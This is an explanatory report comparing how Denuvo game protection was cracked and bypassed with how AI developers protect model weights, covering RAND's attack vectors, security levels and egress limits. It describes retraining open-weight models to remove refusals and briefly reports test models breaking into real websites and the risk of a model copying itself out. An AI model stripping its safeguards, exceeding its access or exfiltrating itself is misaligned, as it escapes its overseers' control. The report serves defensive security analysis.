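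OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum schemes. According to the company's statement, reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the attack needs a quantum computer and beats earlier methods only at key sizes much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still recommended both schemes, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in them.

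### Safeguards that resist retraining

Sealed hardware can't help developers of open-weight models, but these developers can try to make a model's restrictions hard to remove. This is also a form of delay, which researchers measure by how much retraining an attacker needs, usually counted in training steps. In each step, the attacker runs a small batch of text through the model and slightly adjusts its weights.

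Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that safeguards added this late had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. The researchers instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

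Ten thousand steps is a large improvement, but it isn't much computation. A common estimate for training is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

This attack would take 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million operations, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A modern AI chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours, at a cost of about $26 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. Retraining a trillion-weight model on as many tokens would take about 1,250 chip-hours and cost under $4,000, if all its weights are active for every token. Nobody knows whether filtering would protect a model of that size equally well. The attacker would also have to collect the text and know how to use it, which may be harder than paying for the chips.

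Without retraining the model, a user can restore some of the knowledge that filtering removes. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model that can find and fix software flaws has most of the skills needed to exploit them. A developer can't filter out those skills without making the model worse at programming.

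Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI tested their safeguards by attacking them. It had filtered some hazardous material from the models' training data. It then retrained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tasks, with web browsing for the biology. The retrained model almost never refused, but it remained less capable in these areas than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. OpenAI could therefore release gpt-oss without relying on the refusals to last. A developer whose open-weight model is above that threshold would have to rely on them, or on filtering that an attacker may be able to undo with a few thousand chip-hours of training.

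## How long protection has lasted against determined crackers

Publishers have used Denuvo on big-budget PC games since 2014, so there are twelve years of evidence on how long it delays piracy. The time from a game's release to the first working pirate copy has ranged from about an hour to more than a year and a half.

### How Denuvo gains time

Denuvo's main product, Anti-Tamper, guards a game's code against changes, including changes to its licence check. When a customer first starts the game, the software sends a server proof of purchase and details of the computer's hardware. The server returns a licence ticket valid only for that hardware. If the customer copies the game and the ticket to another computer, the hardware details no longer match and the game won't run.

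Like Dodd's protection for *Spyro*, Denuvo has checks in many parts of the game's own code, but some of the game's calculations also use values that depend on the ticket. Deleting one of these checks leaves the game without a number it needs, so the cracker has to work out the right number and supply it. Heumann's partial success with *Hogwarts Legacy* took about 2,000 changes.

Obfuscation makes each of these places slow to read. Denuvo translates parts of the program into instructions for an invented processor, which the game simulates as it runs. A debugger shows the simulator running, so the cracker has to work out what the invented instructions do. The simulation uses processor time, so developers have to keep it out of code that runs many times per frame. Tom's Hardware describes adding Denuvo to a game as difficult work that comes during the busiest part of a project and can undo weeks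 of optimisation.

The checks are in different places in every game. Someone who has cracked one game knows what to look for in the next, but still has to find every check again. According to Tom's Hardware, this takes technical skill, stubbornness and free time, and few people who have all three will work for nothing.

### Times to crack since 2014

The early entries in this table are approximate and come mostly from Tom's Hardware's history of Denuvo.

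| Date | Game or version | Time from release to first public crack or bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First version | About a month |
| 2016 to 2017 | Upgraded version | Up to about a year and a half |
| October 2017 | Same generation, after crackers caught up | Often less than a day |
| 2018 | Version with an added obfuscation layer, VMProtect | Weeks or months |
| 2020 to 2025 | Later versions | Most games stayed uncracked; *Star Wars Outlaws* lasted 19 months |
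| Early 2026 | *Resident Evil Requiem* | About an hour (bypass); less than two months (crack) |
| 6 October 2026 | *Star Wars: Galactic Racer*, updated version | About three weeks (bypass); about five weeks (crack) |
| End of October 2026 | *Phantom Blade Zero* | Release day (bypass); less than a month (crack) |

Experts have repeatedly misjudged what would happen next. In January 2016, the Chinese cracking group 3DM was close to giving up. Its founder, Bird Sister, wrote that if protection kept improving at the same rate, there might be no free games left in two years. By October 2017, Schneier noted, crackers were regularly cracking Denuvo games within a day. Denuvo became more effective in 2018, less effective in 2019, and then had its best years.

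Denuvo's best years were due in large part to a shortage of crackers. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two people, Empress and later voices38, were working on it. Empress reportedly cracked *Hogwarts Legacy* in a few days, while *Star Wars Outlaws*, released in August 2024, was not cracked until 19 months later, in March 2026, according to PlayGround.ru's *Star Wars Outlaws взломан*. That difference is far too large to attribute to the protection alone.

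When so few people are cracking games, most games stay uncracked because nobody has got to them yet. Suppose one cracker needs three weeks per game and publishers release 40 protected games a year. The cracker can finish about 17 of them, so at least 23 are still uncracked at the end of the year, although each would take only three weeks to crack. A publisher looking at those 23 games might conclude that the protection lasts a year. With three more equally skilled people, the group could crack all 40.

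### One bypass for every game

In December 2025 a group called MKDev used a hypervisor to give Denuvo false information about the computer running *Persona 5 Royal*, and published an explanation of how the method worked. All of Denuvo's checks passed without anyone having to find them or read the obfuscated code around them.

This made the method a class break. Denuvo had made each game laborious to crack by building the checks into it separately, but the same trick worked against all the checks. Other groups applied MKDev's work to *Borderlands 4* and then to new releases. The protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* lasted about an hour. TorrentFreak reports that *Assassin's Creed Shadows* was also cracked after long resisting attempts, and that the method worked on other companies' DRM too.

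By late April 2026, HotHardware had relayed reports that pirates could crack or bypass every single-player Denuvo game outside virtual reality (VR). In *Denuvo may have reached the end*, Maruccia traces the claim to a list kept by CrackWatch, a Reddit forum that follows game cracking. The forum's members are enthusiasts, so their list is not an independent test, but anyone who downloaded the games could have contradicted it. The VR games may have survived only because nobody had tried to crack them yet. DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the bypasses, was reportedly still looking for working copies.

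A full crack still took skilled work on each game. According to Maruccia, voices38 needed less than two months to crack *Requiem* and called it the hardest job so far, even though its protection had only two new features compared with that of *Doom: The Dark Ages*, which voices38 had cracked less than a month earlier. Denuvo's obfuscation still slowed full cracks, as its makers intended, but pirates who used the bypass didn't have to get through it.

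### Why some pirates wait for a crack

Unlike a hypervisor bypass, a crack doesn't expose pirates to the risks of turning off Windows security features and trusting a stranger's hypervisor. An administrator of the forum where pirates share these bypasses warned that even a hypervisor written by honest people could contain a flaw that gave an attacker complete and undetectable access.

At first this put off some distributors of pirated games. FitGirl, who compresses games for easier download, refused to carry the bypasses while users had to disable security features. She changed her mind when the bypass developers dropped one of the worst requirements, though others remained. She labelled the bypassed games and promised to replace them with ordinary cracks when they appeared. By the end of March, TorrentFreak had heard of no major incidents. The bypasses ran less reliably on Intel processors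 than on AMD ones at that time.

Nobody has published a count of how many pirates waited for a crack or bought the game because of these risks, but demand was high enough that voices38 kept working on cracks for games that already had a bypass. A publisher whose game has a bypass on release day may therefore still get some of the delay it paid for, because more cautious players may not use the bypass.

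### What an update can restore

Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, promised in March to release updated versions for the affected games. Kirigiri, one of the people behind the bypasses, argued that Denuvo could never reliably detect them because it runs as an ordinary program above Windows, while the hypervisor runs below it. Irdeto told TorrentFreak that it neither needed nor intended to move its own software deeper into the system.

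The company could also make games contact its servers more often. HotHardware reported in April that the publisher 2K and Denuvo might require an online check every 14 days for some titles, but its only source was Pirat_Nation, an X account that posts piracy news. FitGirl suggested daily checks were also possible, but thought pirates might bypass them. Either schedule would annoy paying customers who play offline.

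An update that did work arrived with *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* on 6 October. PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto улучшила защиту Denuvo в Star Wars* reported that, unlike most of the year's releases, the game had no bypass at launch. One person involved in the bypasses blamed an updated version of Denuvo and predicted that somebody would eventually solve the problem. By 29 October, a group called ARTIFACT had released bypasses for *Galactic Racer* and *Planet Zoo 2*, which also used the updated protection, according to PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взломы для Star Wars*. PlayGround.ru's *Voices38 взломал STAR WARS* reports that Voices38 had fully cracked *Galactic Racer* by 12 November. The technology site GSMinfo gives the same sequence of events.

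A three-week delay is useful to a publisher because, on the earlier estimates, it prevents about half of the revenue loss from a release-day crack. It also contradicts Maruccia's suggestion in the spring that any further update might come too late to matter. But the next game, *Phantom Blade Zero*, had no such delay. ARTIFACT had already done the work on *Galactic Racer*, and PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом защиты Denuvo для Phantom Blade Zero* reports that the group had a bypass ready the day the game came out, at the end of October.

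How much protection a game gets from an update therefore depends on when it comes out. Suppose each new version holds for h weeks after its first appearance, and the vendor releases a new version every T weeks, where T is at least h. If games come out evenly over time, their average delay is

average delay = h² ÷ 2T

If h is three weeks and the vendor releases a new version every twelve weeks, the average delay is 0.375 weeks, or less than three days, and three quarters of the games get no delay. Releasing a new version every three weeks would raise the average to ten and a half days. To give every game the full three weeks, the vendor would need a new version for each one, different enough that the last bypass didn't help crack it. Dodd recommended something close to this, and it would remove much of the reason for buying protection from a shared supplier.

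For a game that pirates already have, an update can protect only later additions, such as new levels.

### The case against voices38

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 in a federal court in California. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that this appears to be the company's first suit against a cracker in an American court. Earlier that month, voices38 had released cracks for five Denuvo-protected games in one day. The complaint lists 26 games, from *FIFA 20*, which later editions replaced years ago, to the recent *007 First Light*.

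Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of these games, so it can't sue for copyright infringement. It is suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or distributing tools for breaking one. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue, and Denuvo says the cracks harm its business of selling copy protection. It wants damages and an order barring voices38 from circumventing its protection in any game, including future ones. No court has ruled on the allegations, and none of the publishers has joined the suit.

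Denuvo first has to identify the person it is suing. Crackers normally have to buy a game before they can work on it, so there may be payment records. The company listed seven Steam accounts, one Reddit account and one Discord account that it linked to the cracker voices38. In October the court let it demand identifying information from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Van der Sar describes the replies in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord had no email address, phone number or IP address for the account, which had been deleted. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records with seven different email addresses, inconsistent billing names, and billing and login data from countries including Germany, Brazil, India and Kazakhstan.

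By late November Denuvo had identified nobody, and it asked for another 90 days to pursue email companies, internet providers and cryptocurrency payments. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) gives the requested deadline as 15 March. One of the Steam accounts had disappeared on the day the court approved the demands, which Denuvo took as a sign that voices38 was following the case. Voices38 had responded to news of the suit by writing "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal," and released cracks of *Atomfall* in October and *Phantom Blade Zero* in November.

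The suit may still have frightened other people. DenuvOwO disbanded in late September, after releasing bypasses for more than 60 games, and *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) links its departure to the suit. The complaint doesn't name DenuvOwO, and the group has no known tie to voices38, according to Tamindir's *Denuvo, Oyunları Crack'leyen Hacker'ın Peşine Düştü*. If the group disbanded because it feared being sued next, the suit removed one of Denuvo's most productive opponents before Denuvo had identified anyone.

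But the bypass did not depend on DenuvOwO. Sobiraj mentions a forum user who suspected that every release contained the source code, which would make it easy for others to continue. A month later, ARTIFACT was defeating an updated version of Denuvo. Legal pressure works best when only a few people can crack the protection, as was the case between 2020 and 2025. Once someone has published a method, scaring off its best-known users delays further cracks less.

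Even a complete victory in court would not restore protection to the 26 games, so the benefit would go to games that are still protected. Denuvo could use an order against voices38 to get accounts and download links removed more easily, and a ruling might deter newcomers.

### Windows Baseline Protection

A planned Windows feature may help Denuvo. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft published details of Windows Baseline Protection, which checks whether eight existing Windows 11 security features are switched on. They include virtualisation-based security, memory integrity and a requirement that drivers, the programs that control hardware, be signed. The hypervisor bypasses have generally required users to switch some of these features off. Microsoft plans a general release in 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11に新セキュリティ機能、設定によってはアプリが起動できなくなる可能性* (2026).

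A program can use Windows to find out whether the computer passes all eight checks. If the computer fails any, the developer decides whether the program shows a warning, limits some functions or doesn't start. The developer can also request a token backed by the computer's security chip and have a server verify it, which is a form of attestation. GSMinfo notes that Denuvo could use the system to block computers set up for a bypass, but that it has not announced any plan to do so.

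The token would matter more than the simple yes or no about Windows' security settings, which a hypervisor that already gives Denuvo false answers might also fake. Forging a token that a server will accept should be much harder, because the evidence comes from the security chip. However, the game would then have to contact a server and depend on something in the reply. That would bring back the objections to frequent online checks, and a cracker could still change the game's code to remove the request.

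Using the baseline would also shut out some paying customers. In 2022 Microsoft explained how to turn off memory integrity to make some games run faster, and anyone who did so will fail the check until they turn it back on. Some older computers lack the hardware or drivers to pass, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11 is getting a security checkup*. Microsoft also plans to tighten the requirements over time, so a computer that passes one year might fail the next. A publisher would have to weigh these lost customers against the pirates it kept out without a good count of either.

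Microsoft has made the bypasses slightly less convenient. In October it began turning on memory integrity automatically on more computers, though it leaves the feature off for people who have already disabled it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft promises to make more Windows 11 PCs secure by default* (2026). More pirates will now have to turn the feature off themselves to use the bypasses.

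### Volunteers and funded attackers

The people who broke Denuvo mostly chose their own targets and worked in their own time. They may have earned some money from it, since voices38 publishes cryptocurrency addresses with each release, but no employer assigned them games or deadlines. A volunteer who gets bored, busy or worried about a lawsuit can stop. That is a large part of why so many games stayed uncracked for so long between 2020 and 2025. A publisher can't expect protection to last as long against a criminal group or a state that wants one particular program.

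A funded attacker can also assign more people. Voices38 cracked *Galactic Racer* in a little over five weeks, so someone working alone spent at most about five person-weeks on it after release. An operation in RAND's OC3 class, which is well short of a state's best, has ten professionals for several months, which comes to 130 person-weeks over three months. Ten people won't work ten times as fast as one, and few professionals have Empress's experience with Denuvo, but an attacker with a budget of up to a million dollars can try to hire someone who does.

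The drawbacks that limit a bypass among ordinary pirates hardly matter to an attacker such as a spy agency. A player may not want to switch off the security features on a computer that also holds their passwords and photographs, but an agency can run the program on a spare offline machine with nothing else on it. The agency also needs the bypass to work only in its own laboratory, not on thousands of different home computers.

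Volunteers also help the defender by publishing what they make. Denuvo could obtain the bypasses, study them and design the October version to resist them. An attacker who keeps a method secret gives the vendor nothing to study and no reason to hurry, and can keep using it against new products until someone else discovers the same weakness. Every time in the table ends when a way around the protection was first published, so outsiders can't tell whether someone privately opened *Star Wars Outlaws* during its 19 months without a public crack.

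## How well developers keep served weights from being stolen

A served model's weights are still stored on its developer's machines, so their safety depends on how well a few companies secure those machines.

### Two leaks and no known break-in

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. RAND was referring to these leaks when it counted one case, arguably two.

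Meta and Mistral had already given their weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into either company to leak them. The leaks show the risk of handing out local copies, but they are little evidence of how secure weights are when they never leave the developer's servers. There is no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from such servers.

If a model's weights haven't appeared publicly, how reassuring that is depends on who might have stolen them. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that volunteers like those who crack games have stolen the model, and that they would publish 90 percent of the models they stole. If nothing has appeared, the chance that they stole it falls to about 4 percent. For a state that would keep 90 percent of its thefts secret, the same 30 percent chance falls only to about 28 percent. These numbers are invented, but most of the state attacks that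 RAND's interviewees knew of had stayed secret.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

Because so few thefts are on record, RAND studied how a thief could steal model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

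| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not yet patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A secret weakness built into a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A second, less secure copy of the data |
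| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion or a spy who applies for a job |

Strong protection against one category of attack does nothing about the others. For example, a company that encrypts every disk can still hire a spy. Some attack tools also cost less than security staff expect. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

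The experts then scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each of the five classes of attacker. Each score represents the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND used these scores to estimate that an amateur has under a 20 percent chance of exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software, while the most capable state has over an 80 percent chance. These estimates don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have much more than basic security.

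Each score also covers a single step, and a theft usually takes several. A thief with an independent 20 percent chance at each of three steps has a 0.8 percent chance (0.2³) of completing all of them. A thief with an 80 percent chance at each step has a 51 percent chance (0.8³). Adding a fourth layer of defence with the same odds reduces the first thief's chance to 0.16 percent, but the second still has a 41 percent chance.

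That calculation allows one try at each step. An intruder who fails without setting off an alarm can try again. With two tries at each of three steps, the stronger attacker's chance rises from 51 to 88 percent. Against capable attackers, extra layers therefore help most when a failed attempt triggers a response, such as an investigation or a cancelled password.

The experts agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals could do, but much less about what states could do. They differed most over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's electrical emissions, and over whether states have a ready supply of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. RAND found eight attack vectors that were probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but open to one or both of the classes typical of states. RAND thought its assessments were more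 likely to be too low than too high, because the experts could score only methods they had heard of.

### The five security levels

RAND used these scores to define its five security levels, each of which is a list of measures. If an attack vector first becomes feasible for the fourth class of attacker, the measures against it go into level 4. A developer at level 3 can probably withstand attackers up to the third class, such as criminal groups, but keeping out states takes level 4 or 5.

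The lists start with ordinary commercial security and end with isolated networks and some measures that did not yet exist in 2024. Level 5 is still partly a research programme. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first attempt to turn it into requirements for data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of RAND's authors, proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting that level 5 would need.

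In May 2024, RAND recommended that developers begin with seven measures. They should keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people read them, and have staff use the model through interfaces that don't expose the weights. They should also watch for disloyal insiders, hire outsiders to attack their systems, use several layers of defence and adopt confidential computing. RAND said that none of these measures was widespread but that companies could adopt them all within a year.

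A year later, Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls introduced with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Under one of them, two-party control, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs someone else to approve the request. At the time, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or in closely related areas.

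### At level 3, or just below

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House's National Security Council and has since examined how the two companies protect themselves, said that neither had fully reached level 3. She called that level "well below" what a company needs against a state like China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

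Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments. It said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, since outsiders cannot see many of the measures on RAND's lists. But neither company claimed, in its reported reply, that it could keep out a capable state. Protothema reports that Anthropic called for more investment against state-backed attackers and for industry and government to cooperate, while OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

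Faisal writes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described security for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or better as not good enough at any frontier developer, including Anthropic. The report put sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of undiscovered flaws, "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. Anthropic had excluded almost the same attackers in May 2025. Over the next fifteen months, it went from Opus 4 to Mythos 5 and an even more capable model that it uses only internally, so a thief would now get much more for the same effort. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the August report, describes the company's weight security as "still stuck at ASL-3".

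Excluding insiders may explain why a developer's rating would fall just short of level 3. Anthropic's May 2025 policy counted employees as sophisticated insiders if they had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders with few resources but very good access, so a developer that excludes the employees closest to the weights leaves out some of the people level 3 is supposed to stop, although two-party control would hinder them too.

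Better security measures would slow the companies' research. Rosen lists isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and reducing employees' access. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, adds in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company may never face consequences for poor security, because the public may never learn of a theft. He thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. If a company with a three-month lead accepts measures that slow its research by 20 percent and its rival doesn't, it loses that lead in fifteen months.

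Competition gives each company a reason to wait for the others to improve security first. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 study, told the Financial Times that the government should require the companies to do a lot more. Anthropic intends to complete what it calls "moonshot R&D for security" by the time its models can automate much of AI research. The work is meant to protect the models from the world's best-resourced attackers, but Zvi doubts that it will be enough.

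### Egress limits

Frontier models are very large files, so a developer can hinder theft with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. Anthropic introduced preliminary egress limits with ASL-3 and called them one of its more unusual and experimental controls. They apply to the secure systems that hold the weights, so they should still slow a thief who has got past every other defence.

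The time needed to copy a model out is

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bits per second

Developers often compress weights from two bytes to one, or eight bits, which makes a trillion-weight model one terabyte. These are the times for a file of that size:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
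| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Thirteen minutes is slightly longer than the ten minutes that a government vault door must withstand forced entry. At 10 megabits per second, defenders could take a week to respond and still stop the theft before all the weights are copied.

Customers hardly notice such a limit because text is compact. A 10-megabit connection can carry 625 two-kilobyte answers every second, or 54 million a day. A data centre that sends ten times as many answers needs a limit ten times as high, which cuts a thief's delay to less than a day. Small models also get little protection. A model with seven billion weights, at one byte each, could be copied out in about an hour and a half at 10 megabits per second.

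Unlike Denuvo, an egress limit gives the defender time to respond. If monitoring has a 40 percent chance per day of catching a transfer, the chance of catching it within nine days is 1 − 0.6⁹, or 99 percent. If the daily chance is 5 percent, the nine-day chance is only 37 percent. Both figures assume that the days are independent and are probably too high, since a monitor that classifies the transfer as normal traffic on Monday is likely to do so again on Tuesday. Anthropic said that introducing the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

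Two incidents suggest that security failures are harder to notice than to respond to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models for their own purposes. The route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. In the other incident, which Zvi recounts, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during tests and broke into real websites on three occasions. The company discovered this only when it reviewed its records after events at OpenAI.

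Neither incident involved the systems that hold the weights, and Anthropic presumably watches those systems more closely. But the contractors went unnoticed for longer than the nine days that a 10-megabit limit would delay a thief. The second incident is also relevant because a model might steal the weights. Anthropic's August report assesses the danger of a model copying itself out of the company's control, and lists weight security as one of the defences.

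In May 2025 Anthropic expected to limit outbound data to rates at which stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, but it did not claim to have reached those rates yet. It thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. A developer can do that for a model it uses only in research, but a model that customers use over the internet needs some way to send out its answers.

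### Unix, encryption and music

The British security engineer Alec Muffett thinks all this effort is misplaced. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, he calls RAND's advice good policy for something like a company's personnel database but useless for frontier weights. He has already watched people try to control the source code of the Unix operating system, encryption, and copyrighted music and films, and he thinks the controls failed each time.

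Muffett considers Unix the closest precedent. AT&T owned it and, from about 1975, supplied the source code to universities under strict legal conditions. Universities needed the code for research, but their staff and students largely ignored the conditions, passing copies around and hoarding them. By about 1995 Linux, a free system whose code anyone could read and change, had become a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix later died out.

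The number of people who held copies matters a great deal here. AT&T sent its code to many universities, where people had to read it to do their work. Encryption was even harder to contain, because researchers had published the methods, and in 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book. Every buyer of a music CD had a complete copy. In all three cases the owner was trying to control what people did with something they already had, which is also the problem with copy protection.

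LLaMA fits this pattern well, because Meta distributed it much as AT&T distributed Unix. A served model doesn't, because its customers never hold the file, and Brundage points out that even the developer's own researchers can do almost all their work without direct access to it. The developer can therefore keep the file secret on a few monitored systems, which it couldn't do if a thousand universities had copies. But this depends on the developer actually limiting access, and the Unix precedent becomes relevant again if hundreds of employees and contractors can read the file.

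Muffett's precedents apply better to ideas than to weights, since nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a research insight can't be confined to one file, because it also exists in documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass it on in a short conversation. Brundage accepts this and expects protecting most such secrets to cost too much.

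A secret can also lose its value because others build an alternative and don't need to steal it. This happened to AT&T when Linus Torvalds and other programmers wrote Linux. Muffett sees the same thing happening with AI, only faster. Less than two years after the LLaMA leak, hobbyists were running a freely available model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. He concludes that companies should publish as much as they can and stay ahead by innovating.

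Brundage would reply that the best models are still worth guarding even when others are free. By the time anyone can download an equivalent of last year's model, the developer has a new one that cost more to train, and some models will be sensitive because of their training data or what they are used for. He also thought people overestimated distillation as a substitute for the original weights. Muffett is mostly concerned with who wins the market. His argument doesn't deal with a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, which would remain dangerous even after a competitor overtook it.

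Brundage cites two precedents to show that protection can work. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on an American city, even though the weapons must always be ready for use. Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites, routinely protect private keys that billions of people rely on every day and that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

These comparisons are encouraging but imperfect. A certificate authority can keep its most important key offline and bring it out only occasionally, to approve lesser keys for daily use. A developer can't serve lesser weights without giving customers a worse model, so the real weights must constantly sit in the memory of many chips. In one respect the weights are easier to guard, because they are large enough for an egress limit to slow their theft, while a key is too short for any such limit to delay it noticeably.

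Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than training it again, though he doesn't expect perfect security. RAND's fifth class of attacker can spend up to a billion dollars on one operation, and Brundage cites a similar estimate for Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant. He thought training a single model would soon cost more than that, if it didn't already. By his standard, a defence that forced a state to spend as much as Stuxnet cost would not be enough for the most expensive models.

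## What a delay is worth when a frontier model leaks

When someone steals a frontier model's weights, the developer can lose sales, and the developer or its country can lose its lead over rivals. Criminals or terrorists could also use the model to harm other people. Delaying piracy works for games because most of the money comes in the first weeks. A model's sales and lead also shrink with time, though more slowly, but the harm from misuse may not shrink at all.

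### How long a model stays ahead

A closed model loses much of its commercial value when anyone can download an open-weight model that does the same work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

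In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI gives this result less weight because it had few such simulations.

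In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's own estimate for hacking, based on Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists the group's earlier findings.

| Published | Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
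| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking (models from January to September 2025) | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking (two models from 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. They may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions are unpublished, and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, an estimated lag of four months could be nearly eight.

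However, only part of the gap may matter to customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. Open-weight models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI's longest test runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

### A game's weeks and a model's months

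Suppose customers pay for what a model can do beyond the best free one. If free models need four months to catch up, about half of that advantage is left after two months. The formula for games halved the loss from a crack every three weeks. The same kind of formula for a model is

share of sales still to come = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time since release and h is the halving time. A lag of four months gives a halving time of roughly two months, and a lag of eight months gives roughly four.

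| Time since release | Game, h = 3 weeks | Model, h = 2 months | Model, h = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 25% | 62% | 79% |
| 12 weeks | 6% | 38% | 62% |
| 26 weeks | 0.2% | 13% | 35% |
| 52 weeks | Almost nothing | 2% | 13% |

Twelve weeks of protection covers 94 percent of the game's sales. To cover the same share of a model's sales, the developer has to keep the weights safe for eight months with the shorter halving time and sixteen months with the longer one. The argument for delay therefore also applies to a model's sales, but the protection has to last about three to six times as long.

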